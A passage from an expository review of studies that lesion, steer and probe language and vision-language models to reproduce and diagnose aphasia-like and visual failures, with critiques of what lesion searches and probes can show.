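*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, works in the opposite direction, starting with a type of aphasia and searching for a set of attention heads whose removal would produce it. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks that people in AphasiaBank had also done.

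A classifier judged the answers. It had learned from AphasiaBank transcripts to recognise healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and a combined class for two other types. It had also learned a class called "model scrambles" from 259 examples of machine failures, such as stray brackets and endless loops. Without this class, a search could easily mistake a broken model for an aphasic one. The search had three steps:

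1. Remove each attention head on its own, and record how probable the classifier considers the target type.
2. Rank the heads by this probability, and remove the top ones together, adding one head at a time until the probability passes 0.5.
3. Put back every head that the lesion can do without.

Each search targeted aphasia of any type, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. Across 11 models and two tasks, 54 of the 66 searches succeeded: all 22 for aphasia of any type, 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. With 101 heads removed, one version of Llama 2 began its story "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered that it knew the story. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

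The classifier was much less reliable for Wernicke's aphasia than for the other classes. It correctly labelled only 38% of transcripts from people with that type when no copy of the text was in its training data. It also gave the Broca label to "You have to ask for it!", which is a complete sentence. A search that tries lesions until the classifier assigns the desired label may find such classification errors as well as real symptoms.

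### Why a successful search is weak evidence

The search kept only lesions that produced Broca-like text, so its result doesn't show that the 101 heads normally keep speech fluent and grammatical. The result would look much the same if damage anywhere in the model occasionally produced such text by accident.

How many accidents should we expect? A comparison method in the same study gives a rough idea. It made 2,272 lesions, each of which removed the most important 1% of the weights in one matrix, without choosing them by their symptoms. Only three produced Broca-like answers and none produced Wernicke-like ones. Now suppose that every attempt in a search has the same small chance *q* of success, about 0.13%, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

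1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

With 3,000 attempts this is 98%. The first two steps of the search can take that many attempts in a model with 1,600 heads. The real attempts are not independent, since each set contains the previous one, and removing heads may have a different rate of success. But the calculation shows why we learn so little from finding a lesion after a long search. To answer the inverse question, we would need to know how often unselected lesions at each site produce the symptom.

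Other searches produced the same symptoms by damaging other parts of the model. In the seven older models, removing attention heads produced these symptoms in 38 of 42 searches. Removing small shares of feed-forward weights instead did so in 36, although six of those answers were repetitive. Broca-like text alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the fault lies in attention or in the feed-forward part.

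The last step of the search restores heads that are not needed to produce the target symptom. In most of the final lesions, leaving any single head undamaged then removes the symptom. The researchers recognise that this result follows largely from the method. It therefore adds little evidence that every head has an essential role.

The positions of the heads can also be misleading. In the larger version of Llama 2, removing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the Cinderella story unchanged. These heads tied in the ranking, and the search took tied heads in order from the first layer upwards. A lesion that includes many of them may contain more heads from early layers simply because of that order.

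A lesion's effect on new prompts is a better test of its function, because the search could not select for that effect. If the heads in a Broca lesion supported grammar, removing them should produce Broca-like text whenever the model tells a story or describes a memory. The researchers tried the Broca and Wernicke lesions on the other narrative task and on five more prompts. The targeted type of aphasia-like error appeared in one of 184 answers.

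The lesions did cause damage on new prompts, but the damage was general. Across all 54 successful lesions, the models typically answered four of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, down from 8.5 before the damage. The probability they gave to correct answers in general knowledge and world history typically fell to about 40% of its earlier value. An engineer could reasonably infer that the heads matter for much of what the model does, but not that they serve grammar or meaning in particular.

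Broca and Wernicke lesions also shared many heads. For the same model and task, they typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was about three times what chance would produce. The overlap was already present in the effects of single heads. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. Some of the overlap may have arisen because both searches took tied heads in the same fixed order. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that the two error types have separate sites.

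### The same types without a lesion

The researchers produced the types more consistently by *steering* an intact model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it writes its answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues drove the face units in Topo-Omni in a similar way. The researchers made one direction by comparing transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia with those from healthy people, and made another for Wernicke's aphasia in the same way.

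Unlike the lesions, steering carried over to new prompts. Two experts labelled seven models' answers to prompts that had not been used to choose the steering layer or strength. At least one expert recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and in 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of 76 steered towards Broca's. The two steering directions were very similar, but their small difference was enough to change the type of text.

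Steering also showed that the classifier, which had learned from Cinderella stories and sandwich instructions, could recognise the types on other subjects. It found the targeted type in 67 of 153 steered answers to new prompts, but in only one of 139 answers from the lesioned versions of the same models. The low rate for lesions therefore can't be explained by the classifier failing on unfamiliar subjects.

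In attempts to reverse the lesions, removing the relevant direction from a lesioned model's activations eliminated the target symptom in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those answers were scrambled. Removing random directions eliminated the symptom almost as often, so the result does not establish that the direction and the lesion affect the same function. A symptom that needs a precise combination of damage will disappear after almost any further change, so a convincing repair has to restore normal text.

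Steering and the training on patients' speech that Wang and colleagues used to rank components both produced recognisable types of aphasia while leaving every component intact. Both methods shifted the model towards imitating patients. If a language model started to write consistently Broca-like text, it would therefore be at least as reasonable to check its recent training data, or its activations for an unwanted shift, as to look for a broken head or layer.

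## Reading the site of damage from picture-naming errors

Researchers studying picture naming start with one patient's errors and calculate which part of a model would have to be weak to produce them. They first did this with small models whose parts they had designed themselves. In 2026, two studies gave a large vision-language model the same test the patients had taken.

### Two connection strengths and six kinds of answer

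The *interactive two-step model* of naming has three layers of units, for features of meaning, for words and for speech sounds. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, describe how it names a picture of a cat:

1. The features of a cat receive a jolt of activation, which spreads through the network. After a fixed time, the model selects the most active word.
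2. The selected word receives its own jolt. After another fixed time, the model selects the most active speech sounds, and these form the answer.

Activation includes random noise, so the wrong word or the wrong sound sometimes wins. Connections run in both directions, which lets the sounds of "cat" send activation back to "mat" while the model is still choosing a word. The possible responses are:

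| Response | Example for "cat" | Step that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | cat | Both steps succeed |
| Semantic (related meaning) | dog | First |
| Formal (similar sound) | mat | First or second |
| Mixed (both) | rat | First |
| Unrelated word | log | First |
| Non-word | cag | Second |

In this model, brain damage weakens connections. The strength of the connections between meanings and words is *s*, and the strength of those between words and sounds is *p*. In healthy people, both lie between 0.04 and 0.06. According to the review *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors*, a low *s* is broadly associated with wrong words and a low *p* mainly with non-words.

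To fit the model to a patient, researchers search for the pair of strengths that makes the patient's responses most probable. If the patient gave *n*ₖ responses of type *k*, and the model produces that type with probability *q*ₖ, the search looks for the *s* and *p* that maximise

Σ *n*ₖ log *q*ₖ(*s*, *p*)

Dell and colleagues work through one patient from an earlier case series. The patient had taken the Philadelphia Naming Test, which consists of 175 line drawings of familiar objects. The best fit was *s* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.018:

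| | Correct | Semantic | Formal | Mixed | Unrelated | Non-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 20% | 7% | 15% | 2% | 29% | 26% |
| Fitted model | 21% | 12% | 19% | 3% | 20% | 26% |

The usual measure of fit is the square root of the average squared difference between the two rows. Here it is 0.045, about twice the average of 0.023 across the 103 patients in the study, mainly because the model produces too few unrelated words.

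On this reading, both sets of connections are weak, and those between meaning and words are at about a tenth of their normal strength. Someone who looked only at the semantic errors would probably have missed this, since the patient made so few. In the model, semantic errors are most common when *s* is moderately low. When *s* is very low, they become rarer, presumably because the model then tends to answer with words unrelated to the picture. The fit therefore depends on the whole error profile.

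The model also accurately predicted data that were not used to fit it. Dell and colleagues set a third strength, for the route from heard sounds to spoken ones, using the patient's repetition of made-up words. The model then predicted that the patient would repeat 98% of real words correctly, and the patient repeated 97% correctly. This supports the estimate of *p* more than the estimate of *s*, because *s* has little influence on repetition.

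### Faults the two strengths can't represent

The six proportions add up to one, so the model has to reproduce five independent numbers by adjusting only two parameters. It could easily fail, and for a few patients it does. In an earlier group of 94 patients, it explained 94.5% of the variance in error profiles. *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access* reported that the 1997 version fitted the data poorly, and that its creators' conclusions about the mind would not follow even from a good fit.

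The second criticism matters more for locating faults. A procedure that fits only two connection strengths will always attribute the errors to one or both of them, even if the fault is somewhere else. Dell and colleagues acknowledge that some patients make semantic errors because they have lost knowledge of meaning or can't use it properly. The fit then gives a lower *s*, although the connections may be sound. A patient who misperceived the shapes of animals, at the first stage of the naming cascade, would presumably get a low *s* too, because the model starts after the picture has been recognised.

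Brain scans of the 103 patients support this suspicion. A low *p* was associated mainly with damage to one area, around the front of the parietal lobe. A low *s* was associated with damage to several areas far apart, including the front of the temporal lobe and the prefrontal cortex. Dell and colleagues concluded that *s* probably reflects more than one function. The two strengths were almost uncorrelated across patients (*r* = 0.08), so the fit does separate two kinds of impairment, but one of them may have several causes.

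The model also always produces an answer, although patients often say nothing. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* divides the missing responses among the error types in proportion to how often the patient makes each. Suppose a patient names 40% of pictures correctly, gives non-words for 20% and semantic errors for 10%, and says nothing for the other 30%. The adjusted profile is 40% correct, 40% non-words and 20% semantic errors. This adjustment may discard useful evidence, since Dell and colleagues suggest that damage to the stored forms of words could lead to omissions rather than garbled words.

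Extra tests can separate faults that look alike in a single error profile. In *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, people with aphasia named pictures after waiting one second or five. Some did better after the longer wait, which the study attributes to activation that passes too weakly between levels and needs time to build up. Others did worse, which it attributes to activation that fades too quickly.

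### Noise in one layer of a vision-language model

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the Philadelphia Naming Test to LLaVA 1.6, which has a vision encoder that processes the picture and a 13-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna, that produces the answer. Without damage, the model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly. The researchers used only those 158 and scaled the results up to 175.

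They perturbed one of the language model's 40 layers at a time and left the vision encoder alone. In the chosen layer, they picked between 10% and 100% of the units at random and changed each connected weight *w* to

*w* × (1 + *ε*)

where *ε* is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation *σ* between 1.1 and 2.0. If *ε* is −1.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes −0.1. This is severe damage, since even the mildest setting reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights, and the strongest reverses 31%. Ten shares of units, ten noise levels and 40 layers made 4,000 conditions. Yang and colleagues ran each one 50 times with different random choices.

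A trained classifier sorted the answers into seven types, the six in the two-step model plus "no response". When half the units in a layer were noisy, the errors changed with depth:

- Damage to layers 0 to 9 mostly led to no response.
- Semantic errors, such as "corn" for peas, were most common after damage to layers 17 to 29.
- Invented words, such as "sassd" for tractor, were concentrated in layers 28 to 39 at high noise.

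Roll and colleagues also found that symptoms varied with depth in text-only models, though in a different order. In LLaVA, damage to early layers did more harm overall. Average accuracy was 20% with noise in layer 0 and 72% with noise in layer 39.

The error types overlap a great deal across layers, which limits how well this gradient can indicate the depth of damage. The "corn" answer came from damage to layer 4 and "sassd" from damage to layer 23, both outside the ranges where those errors were most common. The paper's maps of errors by layer also scale each type to its own maximum, so they exaggerate rare errors much as Roll and colleagues' rescaled rates did. When Yang and colleagues rescored nearly 37 million answers, only 2.3% were semantic errors. They also report that invented words made up 50% to 81% of errors at each of the 40 layers. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of responses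 after early damage, unless they left missing responses out of the count. Either way, an invented word is weak evidence of a late fault.

The severity of damage also makes its site harder to infer. As noise in a late layer increased, the answers went from correct to semantic errors to invented words. Increasing noise in early layers quickly led to invented words or no answer. Severe late damage can therefore look like milder early damage, as in Gale and colleagues' network.

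### Many lesions that fit the same patient

For each of 278 stroke patients, Yang and colleagues then searched for a condition that reproduced the patient's errors. They counted a type of response as matched if the model's total was within two standard deviations of the patient's, using the standard deviation of the change between tests in 156 people who had taken the test twice.

Yang and colleagues found a match in all seven error types for 79.5% of patients, and in at least six for 97.8%. Four of the other six patients mostly made formal errors (real words that sound like the target), which LLaVA rarely produces. The researchers explain that the model doesn't index its vocabulary by sound, so disturbing its choice of word tends to produce a non-word instead.

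The high success rate depends heavily on the search and the tolerance. Each patient's match is the best of 200,000 runs. When Yang and colleagues kept the chosen layer, share of units and noise level but took the median of the 50 runs, only 55.8% of patients matched in six types. The tolerance for invented words was about 23 responses, and patients produced 14 on average, so a model that never invented a word would match the average patient on that type.

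The study's baseline suggests that damage to several layers often fits the same patient. A condition drawn at random matched a patient in at least six types 13.4% of the time, so on average about 540 of the 4,000 conditions fit each patient. Each layer accounts for 100 conditions, so 540 matches must involve at least six layers and could involve many more.

If every patient had the same 13.4% chance of a match on each draw, five random draws would include a match for 51% of them. The actual figure was 35%, so some patients probably match far more conditions than others. For a patient who matches few, the errors might narrow down the layer considerably.

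For six patients, Yang and colleagues compared the condition with the best single run and the condition with the best median:

| Patient | Best single run (layer, units, noise) | Best median (layer, units, noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, 30%, 1.6 | 10, 10%, 1.1 |
| 2 | 27, 60%, 1.4 | 28, 80%, 1.3 |
| 3 | 27, 70%, 1.4 | 30, 50%, 1.6 |
| 4 | 22, 60%, 1.4 | 23, 90%, 1.3 |
| 5 | 16, 70%, 1.4 | 21, 100%, 1.4 |
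| 6 | 13, 90%, 1.8 | 21, 60%, 1.9 |

Every condition in the table matched the patient's profile in at least six types. Patient 1's errors are consistent with light damage to layer 10 or heavier damage to layer 34. The layer 34 condition came closer to the exact profile, but both were within the variation the study allows for a repeated test. Yang and colleagues call the solutions degenerate, meaning that different conditions give the same result.

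The table is less discouraging for patients 2, 3 and 4, whose two layers are at most three apart. Their errors may identify a region of the model, even if they don't identify a single layer. But the table lists only two winners per patient, so it doesn't show how widely the other matching conditions are spread.

The errors were even less useful for identifying which units in a layer were noisy. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues damaged the units that responded most distinctively during naming, and 58.3% of patients had a match in six types, compared with 59.4% when the damaged units were chosen at random.

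Yang and colleagues present the layer and noise settings as a compact description of an error profile. They don't claim to have located damage in a patient's brain, and they warn that similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms.

### From patients' symptoms to brain damage

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), who included several of the same researchers, had used the same model in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. Their aim was different: they wanted to use damaged brains as an outside standard for judging what the parts of a language model do.

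They first trained a model to predict lesions from symptoms in people. For each of 24 brain regions involved in language, a linear regression used a patient's mix of errors to predict how much of the region a stroke had destroyed. They used 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for a sentence-completion test, and predicted each patient's damage from a regression fitted to all the others. This tested whether errors could reveal the site of damage, and the results were modest. The best-predicted region was a bundle of nerve fibres linking the front and back of the brain, where naming errors explained 26% of the variation in damage.

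Fridriksson and colleagues then added noise to single layers of LLaVA's language model and put the resulting errors through the map. The output was a virtual brain lesion for each condition. To check it, they found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, averaged their real lesions, and correlated the average with the virtual lesion. They compared this correlation with the one for five patients picked at random:

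| | Picture naming | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions tested | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Similar patients beat random ones | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |

The agreement in the second row is above the 50% expected by chance, but only slightly. In naming, the mean gain is far below the median, which suggests that in some conditions the similar patients did much worse than random ones.

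The comparison also provides little evidence about LLaVA, because it doesn't take into account which layer was damaged. The map was trained on these same patients to link error profiles to the regions that tend to be damaged. Given any profile with many semantic errors, it will predict damage to the regions associated with such errors, and the patients with the most similar errors will tend to have damage there. Randomly generated but plausible error profiles might do as well. Running them through the map would show how much of the 67% comes from the language model.

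Fridriksson and colleagues raise a version of this problem. Conditions with many semantic errors led to virtual lesions lower in the brain, along a pathway associated with meaning, while those with many sound errors led to lesions along an upper pathway associated with speech sounds. Patients show the same division. The researchers caution that the division in the model's virtual lesions may come from the patients' data, and so may not reflect anything about how the model is organised.

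They also warn that the same symptom can have different causes in patients and language models. A patient who says nothing may know what the picture shows but fail to find the word, whereas a heavily damaged language model may say nothing because its whole process of generating text has collapsed.

The two studies disagree about which layers of LLaVA produce which errors. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five layers were relatively robust, and that semantic errors peaked with damage to layers 8 to 20. Yang and colleagues found that early layers were the most vulnerable, and that semantic errors peaked with damage to layers 17 to 29. The earlier study included much milder noise and scored answers by fixed rules, and either difference might explain the conflict. Scoring can matter, since Yang and colleagues tried two other rule-based scorers and both missed every "no response",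 mostly counting them as unrelated words. An engineer who used one study's results to diagnose a fault produced under the other's conditions could look in the wrong third of the model.

### What a blind test would require

Neither study tested whether errors reveal the damaged layer of a language model. Fridriksson and colleagues leave the search from patients' errors to layers for future work. Yang and colleagues carried out that search, but a stroke patient has no damaged layer 27 against which to check the answer. The check is possible only with a damaged model:

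1. One researcher damages a layer chosen at random, with a random severity and a new random choice of units, and records the layer.
2. A second researcher sees only the errors, and names the most likely layer using results from earlier runs.
3. They repeat this many times and compare the answers with the record. Guessing would find the right layer one time in 40.

Yang and colleagues already have the data for a first version of this test. They could set aside one of their 50 sets of runs, treat each damaged model in it as a patient, and search the other 49 sets for the best match. A table comparing the layers actually damaged with those recovered would show whether mistakes usually fall on neighbouring layers, as for patients 2 to 4, or confuse the two ends of the model, as for patient 1.

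A harder version of the task would include faults outside the language layers. Both studies left the vision encoder intact, so every search would be limited to the language model. If damage to the encoder also made LLaVA call peas "corn", a method based only on damage to language layers would attribute the error to one of those layers with high confidence.

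## Vision-language models that fail on some images

In the network studies so far, researchers damaged the networks themselves and then looked at the errors. An engineer more often starts with a model that nobody has damaged but that still fails on some images. The engineer has no known fault location to check a diagnosis against, and usually no healthy copy for comparison. The model may not even have a broken part, since it may never have learned the task in training.

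Most open vision-language models, like the LLaVA model in the picture-naming studies, have three parts, which Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, describe:

1. The *image encoder* cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The *connector*, usually a very small network, converts these lists into a form that the language model can take as input.
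3. The *language model* reads the converted patches as if they were tokens, then reads the question and writes an answer.

The image normally comes before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question affects which information the language model uses from the image but not how the model represents the image.

Suppose a model calls a Pekinese a Shih-tzu. The fault could be in any of the three parts:

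| Faulty part | What goes wrong | Where the difference between the breeds is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Both breeds get nearly the same numbers | From the encoder onwards |
| Connector | The conversion loses the difference | From the connector onwards |
| Language model | The difference arrives, but the model doesn't link it to the right name | Only in the answer, or in the last steps before it |

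One kind of error can have many explanations. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions and found that many models kept giving the same response when the visual evidence changed. It lists five possible causes, including tangled visual representations, low image resolution, weak links between image and text, and a preference for whatever answer is most likely in language.

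### Clinical tests of vision

In late 2024, researchers gave three commercial models the sort of tests that neuropsychologists give to patients. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 51 tests, 29 came from clinical batteries, including the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery by Humphreys and Riddoch, and 22 came from a collection based on experiments in psychology. The researchers sorted them into three levels:

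- *Low-level* tests ask for comparisons of simple features, such as the lengths of two lines.
- *Mid-level* tests require grouping parts into a whole, for example to find a shape inside a larger figure.
- *High-level* tests ask what an object is, or whether two views show the same object.

Healthy people's scores were available for 24 tests, and the researchers collected scores for the rest from 60 people online. They counted a model as impaired if it scored more than two standard deviations below the human average, a common clinical threshold. On the 50 tests where they could apply this threshold, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 and Gemini on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50.

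The models did slightly better than people on high-level tests and much worse on the other two levels. They named letters and simple shapes as well as people did when these appeared side by side, but much less accurately when they overlapped. The three models also had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 between their profiles. Their developers have since released much newer models, so the scores reflect only the models available in 2024.

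### Whether poor simple vision means an early fault

A patient who can't compare the lengths of two lines probably has a fault early in visual processing. Because processing cascades from form to meaning to name, a weak early stage weakens the later ones, so a serious early fault should also impair object recognition. But the models recognised objects well, which leaves at least two explanations.

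One possibility is that the models' object recognition doesn't depend on the abilities that the low-level tests measure. A network might recognise a dog from the texture of its fur without representing the length of anything. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found some support for this in LLaVA-NEXT, an open model. It named 67.5% of the objects in a set of photographs, and still named 65.2% when the researchers cut the photographs into patches and shuffled the patches, which distorts an object's shape. It named 52.4% when they kept only the edges, which preserve shape but not texture or colour. The commercial models must have used shape to some extent, since they could name silhouettes and outlines.

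The other explanation is that the encoder registers simple features correctly but the language model has trouble comparing them. Most naming tests were high-level, and most low-level tests required comparisons. In the line-length test, the two lines were even in separate images. A general weakness in comparison would therefore look like a low-level visual deficit. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't balance task types across the levels.

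Some poor scores may not reflect a visual problem. For one mid-level battery, the study's supplement gives instructions that seem to belong to a different test, where a drawing is hidden inside a larger figure. If the models received those instructions, they may have failed because the instructions described the wrong task. Other tests reward answers that match people's habits. In one, a square covers part of a circle, and the model earns a point for judging that the picture resembles a whole circle more than a notched one.

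The pattern of impaired and spared abilities is therefore weak evidence of an early fault. To locate the fault, researchers need to measure what each part of the model represents, which they can do only if they can record its internal activations.

### Comparing the encoder with the whole model

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what an encoder represents with what the whole model answers in *Hidden in plain sight*. They used models whose developers had trained only the connector, so each encoder was identical to one that already worked well on its own.

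In several of their tasks, one picture has a dot on it and a second has four dots labelled A to D. The model has to choose the dot that marks the matching point, such as the same leg on a different animal. To test the encoder directly, Fu and colleagues compared its numbers for the patch under the first dot with those for the patches under the other four, and chose the most similar. They then put the question to the whole model, once with the pictures and once with a blank image. With an encoder called DINOv2, the percentages of correct answers were:

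| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in two views of one scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Choose the nearer object | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match art styles | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

The encoder did far better than the model that contained it, and the model often did little or no better with the pictures than without them. The model also tended to choose certain letters whatever the image showed, which may explain why some scores are below chance.

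Fu and colleagues then applied the same direct tests to the connector and to successive layers of the language model. Accuracy mostly held up, although for some tasks it fell sharply in the last layer. They concluded that the information remains available through almost all of the language model's layers, but that the model fails to use it.

The comparison favours the encoder because the researchers supplied the positions of the dots, while the whole model had to find the dots, read the letters beside them and follow the instructions. Some of the gap may come from these extra steps rather than from difficulty in matching the points. When the researchers later trained the language model on these tasks, it paid more attention to the dots and letters, which fits this explanation.

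Other models do seem to have weaker encoders. Liu and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers adjusted the encoder along with the rest of the model. The original encoder's output did better on all six tasks than the output of the adjusted encoder and connector. In one task, marking the part of a picture that shows a named object, the original scored 59.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct area and the adjusted version scored 51.1. This is close to a fault that nobody planted, with a healthy version for comparison, though the results can't separate damage to the encoder from loss in the connector.

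The language model partly made up for it. Its best internal representations scored 54.6 on the same task and did better than the original encoder on three of the six tasks. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. When they weakened the visual representations by ablating attention in three models, the language model could largely recover performance. Good answers therefore don't rule out a fault in an earlier part of the model, as with self-repair in factual recall.

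### Where accuracy falls for different questions

Chandhok and colleagues placed probes after each of the three parts and compared them with the model's own answers. As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, which should do badly if the ordinary probes are reading information from the model and not just learning the task themselves. The results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, in per cent correct, were:

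| | Probe after encoder | Probe after connector | Probe after language model | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The model's error is category-specific, in that it recognises common objects but not particular breeds and species, even though a simple probe on the encoder's output can tell them apart. The probe results indicate that the information is lost in the language model. Using a larger language model reduced the error but didn't remove it. LLaVA-NEXT identified 31.0% of dog breeds with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, while the probe after the encoder scored about 90% for both.

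The last row is odd because the model's answers are more accurate than the probe after the encoder. The language model gets all its information about the picture from that encoder, and a similar language model scored 25.6% without the picture, almost exactly what guessing would give. The encoder must therefore have passed on more spatial information than the probe found.

The likely reason is that Chandhok and colleagues averaged the numbers for all the patches before training the probe. If one patch shows a dog and another a bench, their average is much the same whichever is on the left. The language model receives the patches separately, so it can still use their positions. Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for the poor spatial scores, but their results suggest that the probe missed much of what the encoder represented.

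### Categories that were rare in training

An earlier study, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found a similar gap between probes and answers in the same model. The percentages of pictures classified correctly were:

| | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |
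| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| Answer chosen by scoring every class name | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| Answer in the model's own words | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |

ImageNet and Caltech 101 contain mostly everyday objects, while the other two sets require the name of a flower species or a model of car. The zero for cars is partly due to the scoring, which accepted an answer only if it contained the exact class name. When the researchers instead checked which class name the model gave the highest probability, and corrected for names that were likely even without the picture, the model got almost half the cars right.

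The two studies got different results from the last layer of the language model. Zhang and colleagues could still identify 96% of the flowers from that layer, but Chandhok and colleagues could identify only 30% of the dogs and birds. The studies used different pictures and probably probed different tokens. Zhang and colleagues probed the tokens of the picture and the question. Chandhok and colleagues describe theirs as output tokens, and their probes score almost the same as the model's answers. If those tokens include the answer, the probes may mostly be detecting the answer the model has already given. In that case, the same layer can seem to have kept or lost the information, depending on which tokens a researcher probes.

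Zhang and colleagues traced the errors to the training data, finding that the model did better on ImageNet classes that appeared there more often. Chandhok and colleagues likewise found that only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concerned dog breeds. The encoder had learned to distinguish the breeds, but the rest of the model had been trained on few examples linking those differences to names.

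A fault of this kind has no obvious location. Zhang and colleagues trained only the connector on labelled ImageNet pictures, leaving the language model unchanged, and the full model's accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as the probe on its encoder. The information had seemed to go unused in the language model, but the original problem may have been a poor match between the connector and the language model, which training either one could correct.

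### Information the model may not use

More recent work has probed every layer of the language model. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, asked three open models yes-or-no questions about charts, pages and other images. One asked whether a picture showed the word "Spencerlan", when it actually showed "Spencerian". The models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT with 13 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured

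gap = highest probe accuracy at any layer − accuracy of the model's answers

If probes at three layers scored 70%, 85% and 75%, and the model answered 72% of questions correctly, the gap between the best probe and the model's answers would be 13 points. Every model had a gap on every task. The best probe was often in a middle layer, so the last layer isn't necessarily the best place to look for information the model has.

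This gap can overstate how much information the model fails to use. Each probe trained on at least 74,000 labelled examples of its task, whereas the model received only an instruction, so some of the probe's advantage may come from that training.

Probes can also miss information because of the order in which the model receives its input. Kawasaki and colleagues found that probes trained only on the image tokens scored close to 50%, which is chance. Those tokens come before the question, so they don't contain information about which question the model has to answer. Even if they represented a black background perfectly, a probe couldn't determine from them whether the answer should be "yes" (to "Is the background black?") or "no" (to "Is the background white?").

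A decline in the later layers is not necessarily a fault either. In LLaVA-OneVision, Liu and colleagues found that information about object outlines peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. They suggest that the later layers shift to producing text. A model that is working correctly may no longer need an object's outline once it has determined the object's name.

The greatest limitation of probing is that a model may not use the information a probe finds, as in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks. For example, a vision-language model might represent a dog's breed in a way that none of its later layers can use.

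### Changing what the probe found

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing it. Suppose a probe detects black backgrounds by computing

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are what the probe has learned. A positive *z* means "black". The researcher can reverse the result by replacing *h* with

*h′* = *h* − 2*zw* / |*w*|²

This changes a *z* of 3 to −3 and leaves everything orthogonal to *w* unchanged. If the model then stops describing the background as black, later layers use that direction or one close to it. If the answer stays the same, later layers may not use the direction, or they may also get the same information from elsewhere.

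The most useful images for finding faults are those that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong. The researcher can strengthen the correct signal for these images. If the model's answers improve, the later layers can use the signal, but it was too weak. If the answers don't improve, the later layers may be unable to use it.

A probe trained on yes-or-no questions may find a direction that represents the answer "yes" rather than the colour black. Reversing that direction would change the model's answer without affecting how it represents the background. The researcher could check for this by making the same change and asking "What colour is the background?"

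The studies above mostly intervened by retraining parts of the model. Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. Kawasaki and colleagues found that training selected middle layers improved the answers and narrowed the gap more than training all the layers.

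As with edits to facts in text-only models, these results show where a repair works, which is not always where the fault is. Retraining can also teach the model a new skill instead of restoring access to information it already had. Zhang and colleagues' success with the connector is therefore compatible with Fu and colleagues' success with the language model, but neither result shows which part was at fault.

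Changing what the model attends to without retraining it avoids this problem. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of a picture that contained the evidence, then highlighted them by masking, which improved accuracy in four families of models. Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have been able to use the evidence in some form. But masking may also help the encoder. When Chandhok and colleagues replaced the background of photographs with black, the probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder improved by 10.8 points and the model's answers by 5.0, so the language model can't account for all of the benefit of masking.

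Researchers can also compare a language model with its earlier version. *A failure of Imagination* (October 2026) compared copies of Qwen and Pixtral models from before and after their visual training. It chose models that did better on a task given as an image than on the same task given as text. According to its title, such models fail to use their visual representations for text, and training on their own outputs can help. A model may therefore have information that it uses for one form of a question but not for another.

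### The same picture with a different question

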